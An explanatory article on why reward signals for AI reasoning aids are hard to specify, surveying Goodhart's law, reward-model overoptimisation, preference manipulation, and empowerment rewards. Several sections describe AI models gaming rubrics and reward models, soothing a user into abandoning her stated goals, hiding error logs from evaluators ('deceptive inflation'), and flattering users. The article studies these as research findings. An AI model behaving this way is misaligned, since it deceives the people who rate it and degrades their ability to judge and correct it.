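# Reward and objective specification for AI systems that support human reasoning

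## Why the objective of a reasoning aid is hard to state

A reasoning aid is an AI system meant to improve a person's own beliefs, plans, decisions or skills. Examples include a tutor that teaches fractions and an assistant that helps a patient think through an operation. Developers now build most such systems on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. They then shape the model's behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The objective is what the designers want the system to achieve. The reward and the objective are different things, though this is easy to forget because they are nearly the same in board games.

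### An easy case and a hard one

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, and when the game ends anyone can count the territory and name the winner. A designer who wants a program that wins can state the whole objective as a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Learning from that reward is still difficult, because it is sparse and delayed. Nearly all moves earn nothing, and the result comes long after the moves that produced it. Working out which moves caused the result is called credit assignment. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) points out that much of reinforcement learning before language models had only a final win or loss to learn from. Computers still mastered Go, because a program can play itself millions of times and the winner of each game is clear.

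Ought, a research organisation that wanted machine learning to help with open-ended questions, gave a hard case in its 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. Someone is deciding whether to keep wearing glasses or have laser eye surgery (LASIK). A good answer depends on facts, such as the risks and costs of the procedure, and on what this person wants and how she weighs different kinds of reason. If the experts who could answer her, human or machine, try only to get a high score for their answers, it is hard to decide how those answers should be scored.

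Help with reasoning can't be scored the way a game of Go can, by counting territory. The results of a decision can take years to appear, and Ought adds that they may be hard to interpret even then. A patient who goes without glasses, for example, never sees how she would have fared with them. She consulted an expert because the expert knew more than she did, so she can't easily check the expert's reasoning either.

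Ought calls a task closed if people can easily check the result, and open-ended if working out what success means is a large part of the work. Very similar tasks can fall into different categories. Persuading Bob to buy a book is closed because it is easy to check whether he bought it, while finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended because much of the work is deciding what would count as helping him.

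### The task, the data and the objective

Machine learning works best with a well-defined task, plenty of data and a clear objective, all of which the game of Go has. In *Our Mission*, an undated statement of its aims, Ought asks what each would be for a system that supports human thinking, and finds that none is obviously present.

The task itself is undefined, because no rules specify how a person and a machine should interact when the aim is to help the person think, as the rules of Go specify what a move is. The LASIK assistant could give a verdict, list considerations, or ask the patient what bothers her about glasses, and each of these is a different product.

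Data on how people reason is scarce. Go programs could train on recorded human games, but thinking happens mostly in people's minds, and records contain only its inputs and outputs. A clinic's files, for example, show that a patient attended a consultation and later had surgery, but they seldom show what changed her mind.

Ought argues that people want better thinking mainly because it leads to plans and understanding that bring better outcomes. It is therefore natural to base the reward on those outcomes, but the system affects them only indirectly. A sentence from the system changes a thought, the thought changes a plan, and the plan affects what happens. The phrase "sparse, delayed rewards" describes this problem. A patient, for example, makes one decision and learns how it turned out years later, by which time her surgeon, her family and luck have also affected the result. A Go program,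 by contrast, has a complete record of the moves on both sides.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers who cannot wait for the outcome use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the objective's place. The proxy is usually a person's opinion of the output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as an imitator of human evaluations, and its scores become the reward for the first model. For a question about LASIK, a rater reads two answers and picks the better one in about a minute. The reward is no longer sparse or delayed, but it also no longer depends on what happens to anyone's eyes.

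Training a system on a proxy for its objective is risky because of Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975, writing about monetary policy. A proxy may track the objective well in ordinary cases, but training searches for anything that raises the proxy, and some of what it finds does nothing for the objective. Ought gives the example of Facebook's news feed: a system that optimises time spent on the page gets very good at keeping people scrolling, whether or not what they see is valuable to them.

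A more detailed proxy has the same problem. Some developers replace the single rating with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria against which a judge, often another model, marks each answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the model still learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, whatever the rubric was meant to achieve. In that work, the gains were concentrated on completeness and on criteria that check whether some item is present. Those criteria were associated with answers that were longer and denser with claims, and that scored worse when judges assessed quality without the rubric. The evidence for this link is correlational, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria without improving its answers overall.

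### Four things one could score

Suppose the patient uses a reasoning aid for half an hour and then makes up her mind. Before the designers choose a proxy, they have to decide what they are trying to improve, and there are at least four candidates.

Developers could score a reasoning aid's answers. If the aid advises a patient about eye surgery, a surgeon who has never met her could check whether the risk figures are right and whether the advice follows from them. But a correct answer can leave her no better off if she misreads it or does not believe it.

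Designers could score the user's satisfaction, which is easy to collect, but results from LASIK patients show how little it can reveal. *Symptoms and Satisfaction of Patients* reports two studies that followed 262 Navy personnel and 312 civilians through the operation between 2011 and 2014. Only 1–2% were dissatisfied with the surgery, and 1–4% with their vision, yet the rates of new visual symptoms (double images, glare, halos or starbursts) three months later were 43% and 46%. The patients had good reason to be satisfied, because symptoms became less common overall and many had been unhappy with their sight beforehand. Still, a reward based on these satisfaction figures would hardly differ between patients with and without new halos, or between advisers who had warned of halos and those who hadn't. These patients had also lived with the results for months, whereas a user who rates a conversation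 as it ends has not yet experienced the outcome of the decision.

Designers of a reasoning aid could score the decision itself. Medicine has a definition of a good decision that came from research on patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and websites that set out treatment options. *An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid*, the protocol for a trial with people considering knee replacement, counts a decision as good if the patient is knowledgeable and the treatment fits her values. The researchers test knowledge with a question, then compare the patient's values with whether she had the surgery. Luck doesn't affect this score, so a patient who understood and accepted a small risk still decided well even if she was unlucky.

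Decision aids can improve measures of this kind. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* cites a Cochrane review in which aids raised knowledge by about 14 points out of 100 across 26 studies. Aids that included an explicit exercise for clarifying values made informed, values-based choices about 1.3 times as common across eight studies. These improvements don't require AI. *Development of a web-based patient decision aid for myopia laser correction method* (Delshad Aghdam, Zarei and Mohammadi, 2024) describes a website for people facing almost exactly the choice in Ought's example. The definition takes the patient's values as given, which is a weakness when the adviser is a persuasive conversational system, because half an hour of conversation could change the values she reports.

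Finally, they could score her later ability to decide alone. If her father asks next year whether he should have his cataracts removed, the test is whether she thinks to ask how common the complications are, and compared with what. She would have to be tested without the aid. This ability can stagnate or decline while the other three scores rise, because an aid that always supplies a correct, agreeable and well-fitted verdict gives her no practice in reaching one herself. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, includes among its concerns that people who rely on AI tools may gradually lose the habit of critical reasoning.

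Which of the four matters most depends on what the person wants help with. Few people need to become skilled at choosing eye operations, so a good decision about LASIK may be enough. A pupil learning algebra needs to be able to do it later, so a tutor that produces perfect homework without teaching the pupil has failed. "Help the user think" does not specify which of the four to aim for, so designers have to choose before they can look for a proxy.

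### From learning algorithms to measurement

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) said that people knew how to use AI only for tasks with clear metrics or fast feedback, and the mission statement added that the algorithms available then could not handle sparse, delayed rewards. The claim about algorithms is now badly out of date. In 2019 Ought was still using human participants in place of machine experts, because no model could answer complicated questions in ordinary language.

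*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, divides the training of these models since 2022 into three phases. In the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) of 2022 and 2023, a reward model scored single replies of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The next models were trained only on whether their final answer was correct. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a hard competition problem. Since 2024, developers have also trained agents that act for 10 to more than 100 turns before the task succeeds or fails.

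The learning rule behind much of this is surprisingly crude. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G

Suppose one attempt in four succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Every token in the successful attempt gets a credit of +0.75, and every token in the other three gets −0.25, whether or not that token helped. Over enough attempts, useful steps appear more often in the successful ones, so the model gradually becomes more likely to produce them.

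The same approach now works on conversations. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) train a tutor on dialogues of up to 22 turns, with one reward at the end and "no turn-level feedback". In their view, the difficulty lies in how to measure learning.

Credit assignment remains unsolved. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single turn, and the survey lists 47 papers since 2024 on improving credit assignment. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, for instance, rewards the model after each question that raises the model's confidence in the right answer. This works for a guessing game or for diagnosing a product fault, but it requires the trainers to know the right answer.

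All these methods need a reliable score, and most of what people want help with doesn't have one. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), training on checkable answers fails for the great majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify correctness. Training on whole conversations instead of single replies doesn't provide a reliable score either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model on entire conversations with a simulated user and rewarded it with the average of a reward model's scores for its replies. The model exploited the same weaknesses in the reward model as it had when trained on single replies, such as favoring replies that stack several questions together.

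Delays also differ in kind. A 22-turn dialogue with a simulated student is long for the algorithm, but it ends, and a computer can rerun it thousands of times. The LASIK decision happens once, and its results emerge over years without anyone recording them. Better credit assignment cannot help there, because the results never reach the training system.

### Ground truth as the bottleneck

Forethought expects this difficulty to matter more as the others shrink. In an article on "AI for epistemics", meaning AI that helps people work out what is true, Forethought argues that the quality of the underlying models was the main limit on such tools two years earlier, but that the limit is now increasingly a lack of development effort. As AI takes over more research and engineering, Forethought expects that anyone with enough computing power will be able to buy that effort. The main limits will then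 be computing power, whether people trust and adopt the right tools, and ground truth, which is a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the system and of the person it advises.

Builders need some signal for what "good" means. Forethought attributes the strength of coding agents partly to programming's excellent ground truth, since running the code shows whether it works. Ground truth does seem to help, but coding also had plenty of data and heavy commercial investment, so it is not a clean test of the claim. Forecasts can also be checked against what eventually happens.

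Conceptual work is at the other extreme. In the article, Forethought asks what makes a clarification actually clarifying "rather than just satisfying". The LASIK assistant might tell the patient that her real question is whether she dislikes glasses or dislikes being seen in them. That could be the insight that settles the matter, or a neat phrase that feels like insight but doesn't help her decide, and she may well give it the same rating either way. Forethought holds that people are poor judges of this in the moment, so training on what they find helpful could easily produce persuasiveness instead of truth. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) had already noted that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

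Forethought concedes that most tools can probably become fairly useful without running into this problem, because the underlying models already make generally sensible judgements. For example, an assistant that describes the risks of LASIK accurately and asks about night driving would help many patients, and developers could build it without a theory of good decisions. Forethought expects the problem to arise when developers try to make a tool very good, because they cannot tell which changes are improvements without a way to assess quality. Human judges can provide some of that assessment, but they become relatively more expensive as machines take over the rest of the work.

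A lack of ground truth might only slow progress, but it becomes dangerous if developers find methods that can build powerful tools without it and those methods are slightly misdirected. Forethought calls the result "epistemic misalignment", meaning that the tools lead people's thinking away from the truth in ways nobody detects. The article treats this as essentially Goodhart's law, made harder because no one can see the measure diverging from the target. AI judges might help, but someone would then have to show that the first judges' errors shrink rather than compound as the process repeats.

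People disagree about how much assurance is enough. One commenter on the Forethought article argued that high justified confidence would require solving metaphilosophy, which means understanding what philosophy is and how it makes progress. The reply was that partial measures and some luck could still lead to a good result, and that even solving metaphilosophy might not be enough, because people might not care about doing philosophy well.

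## Theory of rewards based on the user's own judgement

A reasoning aid trained on its user's opinion influences the person who judges it, whereas Go players cannot change how their game is scored. Theorists have studied the consequences using three sets of models, which cover imperfect predictions of the judge's opinion, judges whose wishes change under the system's influence, and judges who see only part of what the system did.

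### Over-optimising a proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is trained too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to predict the gold model's labels on pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model, whose score they treated as the true reward.

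One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how hard they were optimising, they used the KL divergence from the starting model:

KL = the average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over answers y from the optimised system

Here π(y) is the probability that the optimised system gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows as the system gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true reward followed a simple curve:

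R(d) = d(a − b·d)

If a = 1 and b = 0.1, true reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 1.6 by d = 8, and reaches zero at d = 10. At that point the system is no better than the one the developers started with, although its proxy score has kept rising. These constants are only an illustration. With them, best-of-n would need about 200 billion candidate answers to reach the peak, and Gao and his co-authors tried at most 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model, and for it they found the curve d(a − b·log d), with different constants.

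Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high, but true reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly.

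*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in some newer methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The study used GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact equation.

 

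Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of feedback to the picture. In their model the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Optimisation beyond about log M therefore buys nothing and risks a decline, and extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the formula explained 95–99% of the variation in peak reward. For the smallest reward models, plain log M did just as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

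In all three studies, a model served as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because labels can also differ from what people want. That difference matters most for a reasoning aid. Even if a reward model predicted the LASIK patient's ratings perfectly, so that the curve never turned down, it would still measure only her opinion.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

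Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an extreme case of the same problem. The objectives they consider score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them, which would include the outcome-based reward that Ought found natural for a reasoning aid. In their model, the designer has a true reward r*, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives only a proxy r̂, fixed in advance, but it knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises r̂.

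Performance is defined as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between two benchmarks. The higher benchmark, the "contemporary value" V₀, is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does no harm. The lower benchmark, the "primordial value" V̄, is the true reward that results when a capable agent pursues a goal chosen without any information about those wishes. The definition is intended for settings where V̄ is close to zero and far below V₀, because an agent that rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose destroys most of what people value.

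Their main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of what the agent can bring about. Any proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must then carry at least this many bits of information about r*:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

D is the KL divergence between two coins with those chances of heads, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the primordial outcome. The important term is p, the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specified outcome, averaged over environments. Most safe outcomes will turn out unattainable, so the proxy must identify about 1/p of them before the agent can count on reaching one.

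If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or at least 2.3 billion comparisons between two answers, since each comparison conveys at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could be far larger, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

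The independence assumption is the weak point, because people can usually generalise from one outcome to similar ones. A second version of the theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes that share a reward, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that p would stay tiny, but it assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all out of reach, which seems doubtful for a narrow reasoning aid. A competent assistant could help most patients state the risk of halos correctly, and if p is close to 1, the bound shrinks to a couple of bits. The theorem is therefore more worrying for an agent with wide powers than for a chatbot that discusses eye surgery.

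The paper also proves a more hopeful result: however little information the designer can convey, some proxy will beat V₀ if the agent optimises it gently enough, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. The proof doesn't establish how gently the agent must optimise. The theorems also don't cover a designer who keeps correcting the proxy as the agent works, which the paper describes as a promising way to avoid the problem.

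### Preferences that the system can change

All of this treats the true reward as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and one reward function R. Their "dynamic reward" version adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person might be in:

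M = ⟨ S, Θ, A, T, R_θ ⟩

A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function T describes how the system's actions change both θ and the outside world. The same event can therefore have different scores, depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that request and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her to eat vegetables. Alice then ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

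Carroll and his co-authors give no figures for Alice, so the ones used here come from their example of Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. While Alice cares about her diet, she gives a step without soothing a score of 10 and a soothing step −100. Once soothed, she gives a soothing step 100 and a step without soothing −100. A soothing step puts her in the soothed state, and a step without soothing returns her to caring about her diet.

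Suppose each step is scored by how Alice feels at the time. Over H steps, leaving her alone scores 10H. Constant soothing scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Leaving her alone therefore scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but soothing scores higher over three (100 to 30). The table gives the three-step totals under six of the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare, for an Alice who starts out caring about her diet.

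| Notion of alignment | Who scores each step | No influence | Constant soothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is at that step | 30 | 100 | Soothe |
| Final reward | Alice as she is at the end | 30 | 300 | Soothe |
| Initial reward | Alice as she was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Alice now, for the next step only | 10 | −100 | Leave alone |
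| Constrained real-time reward | Alice at that step, but her preferences must develop as they would without the system | 30 | Not allowed | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Every Alice, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | 30 (caring), −300 (soothed) | −300 (caring), 300 (soothed) | Leave alone |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive to influence her, since soothing her earns more reward even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider it the closest match to ordinary RLHF, where people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Collecting ratings after people have seen the consequences would correct mistaken expectations, but the system would still have influenced the people giving them.

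The objectives that protect Alice go wrong in other cases. Initial reward locks people into their current preferences. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's present preferences would encourage unhealthy patterns of thought if he endorsed them at the time. Initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and a system that optimizes for that ambition makes him one, but he then hates it. A myopic system will serve clickbait, because clickbait scores well at first and disappoints users only later.

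The objectives in the last two rows of the table are safe mostly because they recommend so little. ParetoUD selects the most efficient of the policies that every version of the person prefers to the system's absence. In Alice's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Constrained real-time reward is worse for education, because Θ includes beliefs. Read literally, it forbids a tutor to leave a pupil with any belief she wouldn't have formed without the tutor.

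### Influence that a user would endorse

People often go to a teacher or a therapist because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 when she is tired and at 100 when she is energised. Energised Diana also wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired again, and many people would side with her.

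But Diana's case has exactly the same states, actions and scores as Bob's, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat the personal trainer and the conspiracy feed alike. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, the reason is something outside the model, and the designers have to supply it.

Diana may have good reasons to spend the evening on the couch, and a designer who overrules her in the name of a "higher self" is being paternalistic, because he puts his own judgement in place of hers. Carroll and colleagues rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. Too much caution can also be a mistake, since a tutor that never pushes a reluctant pupil may be no use to her.

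Part of the problem is that the model can't directly represent what someone wants to become. A pupil who signs up for a statistics course wants her beliefs to change in ways she can't yet specify, and her consent seems to distinguish her from Bob. One suggestion for handling changes of belief is to score events as the person would if her beliefs were correct. This would let the LASIK patient change her mind because she had learned how common halos are, but not because the assistant had misled her. It also requires someone to know which beliefs are correct. Another approach, often called empowerment, rewards the system for what the user is able to do, in an attempt to avoid choosing between her preferences.

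### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a person with stable preferences can reward only what she believes happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF with evaluators who have partial information. In one example, an agent installs software and the human sees only a log. The agent can discard error messages instead of logging them, so the human has to guess whether an empty log means nothing went wrong.

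To illustrate the incentive to hide errors, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one is worth −6, and half of installations fail. With honest logs, the average score is 0, which is also the true average. If the agent hides errors, every log looks clean. A human who believes that one clean log in four hides an error gives an average score of 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6 = 3, although the software works no more often than before. Hiding errors raises the score here only because she underestimates the failure rate. If she knew the true rate, her average score would be 0 again.

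Suspicion creates the opposite incentive. Suppose the agent always succeeds, but the same human still suspects a hidden error one time in four. Good work without a log then scores 3, although it is worth 6. If the agent adds a long, reassuring log, the score rises to 5, but the wasted effort lowers the true value to 5 as well. Training favours the long log even though the work is worth more without it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and wasting effort on reassurance "overjustification", and it gives conditions under which RLHF must produce at least one of them. The LASIK assistant would do the equivalent if it left out the halos or padded its answer with studies that the patient doesn't need.

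### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs can recover

If developers knew what an evaluator believed had happened, they could apply her rating to that event. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could conclude that they liked grasping, and reward grasping rather than placing the hand in front of the ball.

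In this theory, a person cares about certain features of an event. The event's true value is each feature's actual strength multiplied by how much she values that feature, added up across the features. Her rating is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes the features have.

Suppose a patient cares about learning something and about feeling reassured. She rates one conversation 8, believing it gave her one unit of each. She rates another 5, believing it taught her one unit and didn't reassure her at all. She therefore values learning at 5 and reassurance at 3. If a check shows that the first conversation taught her nothing, it was worth only 3 to her. The first rating alone would not be enough to work this out, because it would fit equally well if she valued learning at 0 and reassurance at 8. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs across all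 observations cover enough combinations of features.

The method requires developers to know both what the user believed and what actually happened. The paper relaxes the first requirement by showing that a flexible enough model of the user's beliefs can replace the exact one. It proposes building this model from a large AI model but doesn't test the idea. The second requirement still calls for ground truth, but it is easier to meet, since checking whether a patient learned the complication rate is simpler than checking whether she chose well. A reasoning aid makes the user's beliefs harder to model because it supplies many of them, and training may change how it does so after developers have fitted their model.

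### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

Training the system to report honestly what it knows might avoid these problems. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, and a truthful answer as one that is correct. It shows that in suitable environments the two coincide if the system is capable and well informed enough. A designer might therefore reward correct answers in the hope that honesty will follow.

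But an "evaluation simulator", a policy that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge to be true, can earn the same reward. For example, a system might learn from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's labels produce identical answers. The answers differ later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

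If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training conditions.

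This result means that no amount of feedback on answers alone can guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they might favour honest ones, though nothing in the proof suggests that they do. The result also doesn't apply to feedback based on a system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. They assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so a system with unfamiliar concepts could be even harder to question.

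### How large the effects are

These proofs don't show how much harm a particular reasoning aid would do, and small changes in the inputs can completely change the answer. Suppose Alice, once soothed, scores each soothing step at 15 instead of 100. Influencing her then takes 24 steps instead of three to increase the total reward, and at a score of 10 or less it never does. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real person, and Carroll and colleagues offer their examples only as proof that such failures can occur.

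The theorems also describe systems that find the best available strategy, which real training may never reach. A system can't learn a manipulation that takes ten conversations if each training episode lasts for one. The incentive to please has had practical effects, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for flattering users, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often they occur. That would require records of what users believed before and after they used a system, and of how often the change was for the worse.

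## Rewarding what the user is able to do

If Alice used to care about her diet but has stopped worrying about it, an assistant that tries to satisfy her has to choose which of those preferences to serve. Some researchers avoid that choice by rewarding the assistant when the user's own actions have more influence over what happens next, which they call empowerment. Computing empowerment doesn't require ratings or a guess about what the user wants.

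### Counting influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. A person's empowerment in state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is her action, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability with which she picks each action. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that her action reveals about the resulting state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into two terms:

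I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different things could happen, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains once her action is known. Someone watching a roulette wheel sees varied outcomes but has no empowerment, because nothing she does affects them.

Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with two doors, and the right one is locked. She can try either door or stay put, but she can only end up in the left room or the corridor, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If an assistant unlocks the right door, she can reach three places, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The assistant earns the extra 0.58 bits without knowing what is behind the door or whether she wants to go there. If the lock still jams half the time, her empowerment is only about 1.17 bits, because trying the door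 no longer determines where she ends up.

The maximum in the definition is hard to compute outside toy examples. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) replaces it with "effective empowerment", the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. If the woman tries all three actions equally often, unlocking the door raises her effective empowerment from 0.92 to 1.58 bits. If she always goes left, it is zero before and after, so the assistant gets no reward for unlocking the door. The assistant could get more reward by getting her to vary her behaviour, so the measure doesn't rule out influence on her preferences.

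### Learning how much an action matters

To use this as a reward, Myers and colleagues need to estimate how much each of the person's actions changes the future. They sample a state some random number of steps ahead and compare two probabilities:

log( P(future state | current state, her action) / P(future state | current state) )

If her action made that future state four times as likely, this is 2 bits. The average over many samples is the mutual information.

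Estimating these probabilities directly is impractical when a state is an image of a kitchen. Instead, neural networks learn three lists of numbers: φ describes the current state together with her action and the assistant's, φ′ leaves out her action, and ψ describes a later state. The networks are trained to match each current state in a batch to the state that followed it, chosen from a batch of later states. After training, φ·ψ measures how much more likely a later state is, given the current state and both actions, than it is in general, and φ′·ψ measures the same thing without her action. Subtracting the second product from the first gives the log ratio above, plus a constant that doesn't affect training, and the assistant receives the result as its reward.

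The method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) because it uses successor representations, which are representations of which states tend to follow. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant on the reward over a whole episode, so it can act now to give the person influence later. A version limited to the next step did far worse.

Influence is useful only if it helps people get what they want. The paper's argument for this goes through goal inference. In the long run, her actions can't influence the future by more bits than they reveal about her goal. They reveal her goal only if some of them serve it better than others. For a person who picks better actions more often, but not always, the result is

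√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is now effective empowerment added up over time, J is her average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, β measures how reliably she picks better actions, and e is about 2.718. If β is 10 and E is 1, her average reward is at least 0.27.

This is a lower bound, so empowerment can rise while reward falls, as long as reward stays above the bound. The theorem also averages over goals, assuming that the user is equally likely to want any state, and it assumes that she can eventually reach every state. Neither assumption fits a LASIK patient, who wants a specific outcome and can't undo the operation.

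### Gridworlds and kitchens

In the first experiment, a simulated person walked across a grid to a goal, and the assistant could move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, ESR eventually did about as well as AvE, an earlier method that estimates empowerment from how widely the person's positions spread after random moves. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, ESR earned much more reward, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Methods based on inferring the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

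The second experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21–40%. Its larger leads over the other two methods mean less, because neither did clearly better than chance in any kitchen.

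In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot would presumably have produced soup sooner, but following the cook's lead gave her actions more influence.

### Which text to complete

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to real people and a language model. The assistant suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The state is the program so far, and her action is what she writes next. If her next code is easy to predict, writing it gives her little influence over the finished program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when she has a decision to make.

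To find those points, the researchers take an existing program, cut it at a random place, and ask a language model how likely the text after the cut is. They then train the assistant to produce the longest stretch, of i tokens, that satisfies

−log₂ P(next i tokens | program so far) < η

This keeps the probability of the whole stretch above 2^(−η). With η = 0.32, the setting in the simulations, the cutoff is about 80%. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", and the model gives "range" a probability of 0.95, an opening bracket 0.99 and then "n" 0.6. The running product goes from 0.95 to 0.94 to 0.56, so the assistant learns to write "range(" and leave the loop's limit to her.

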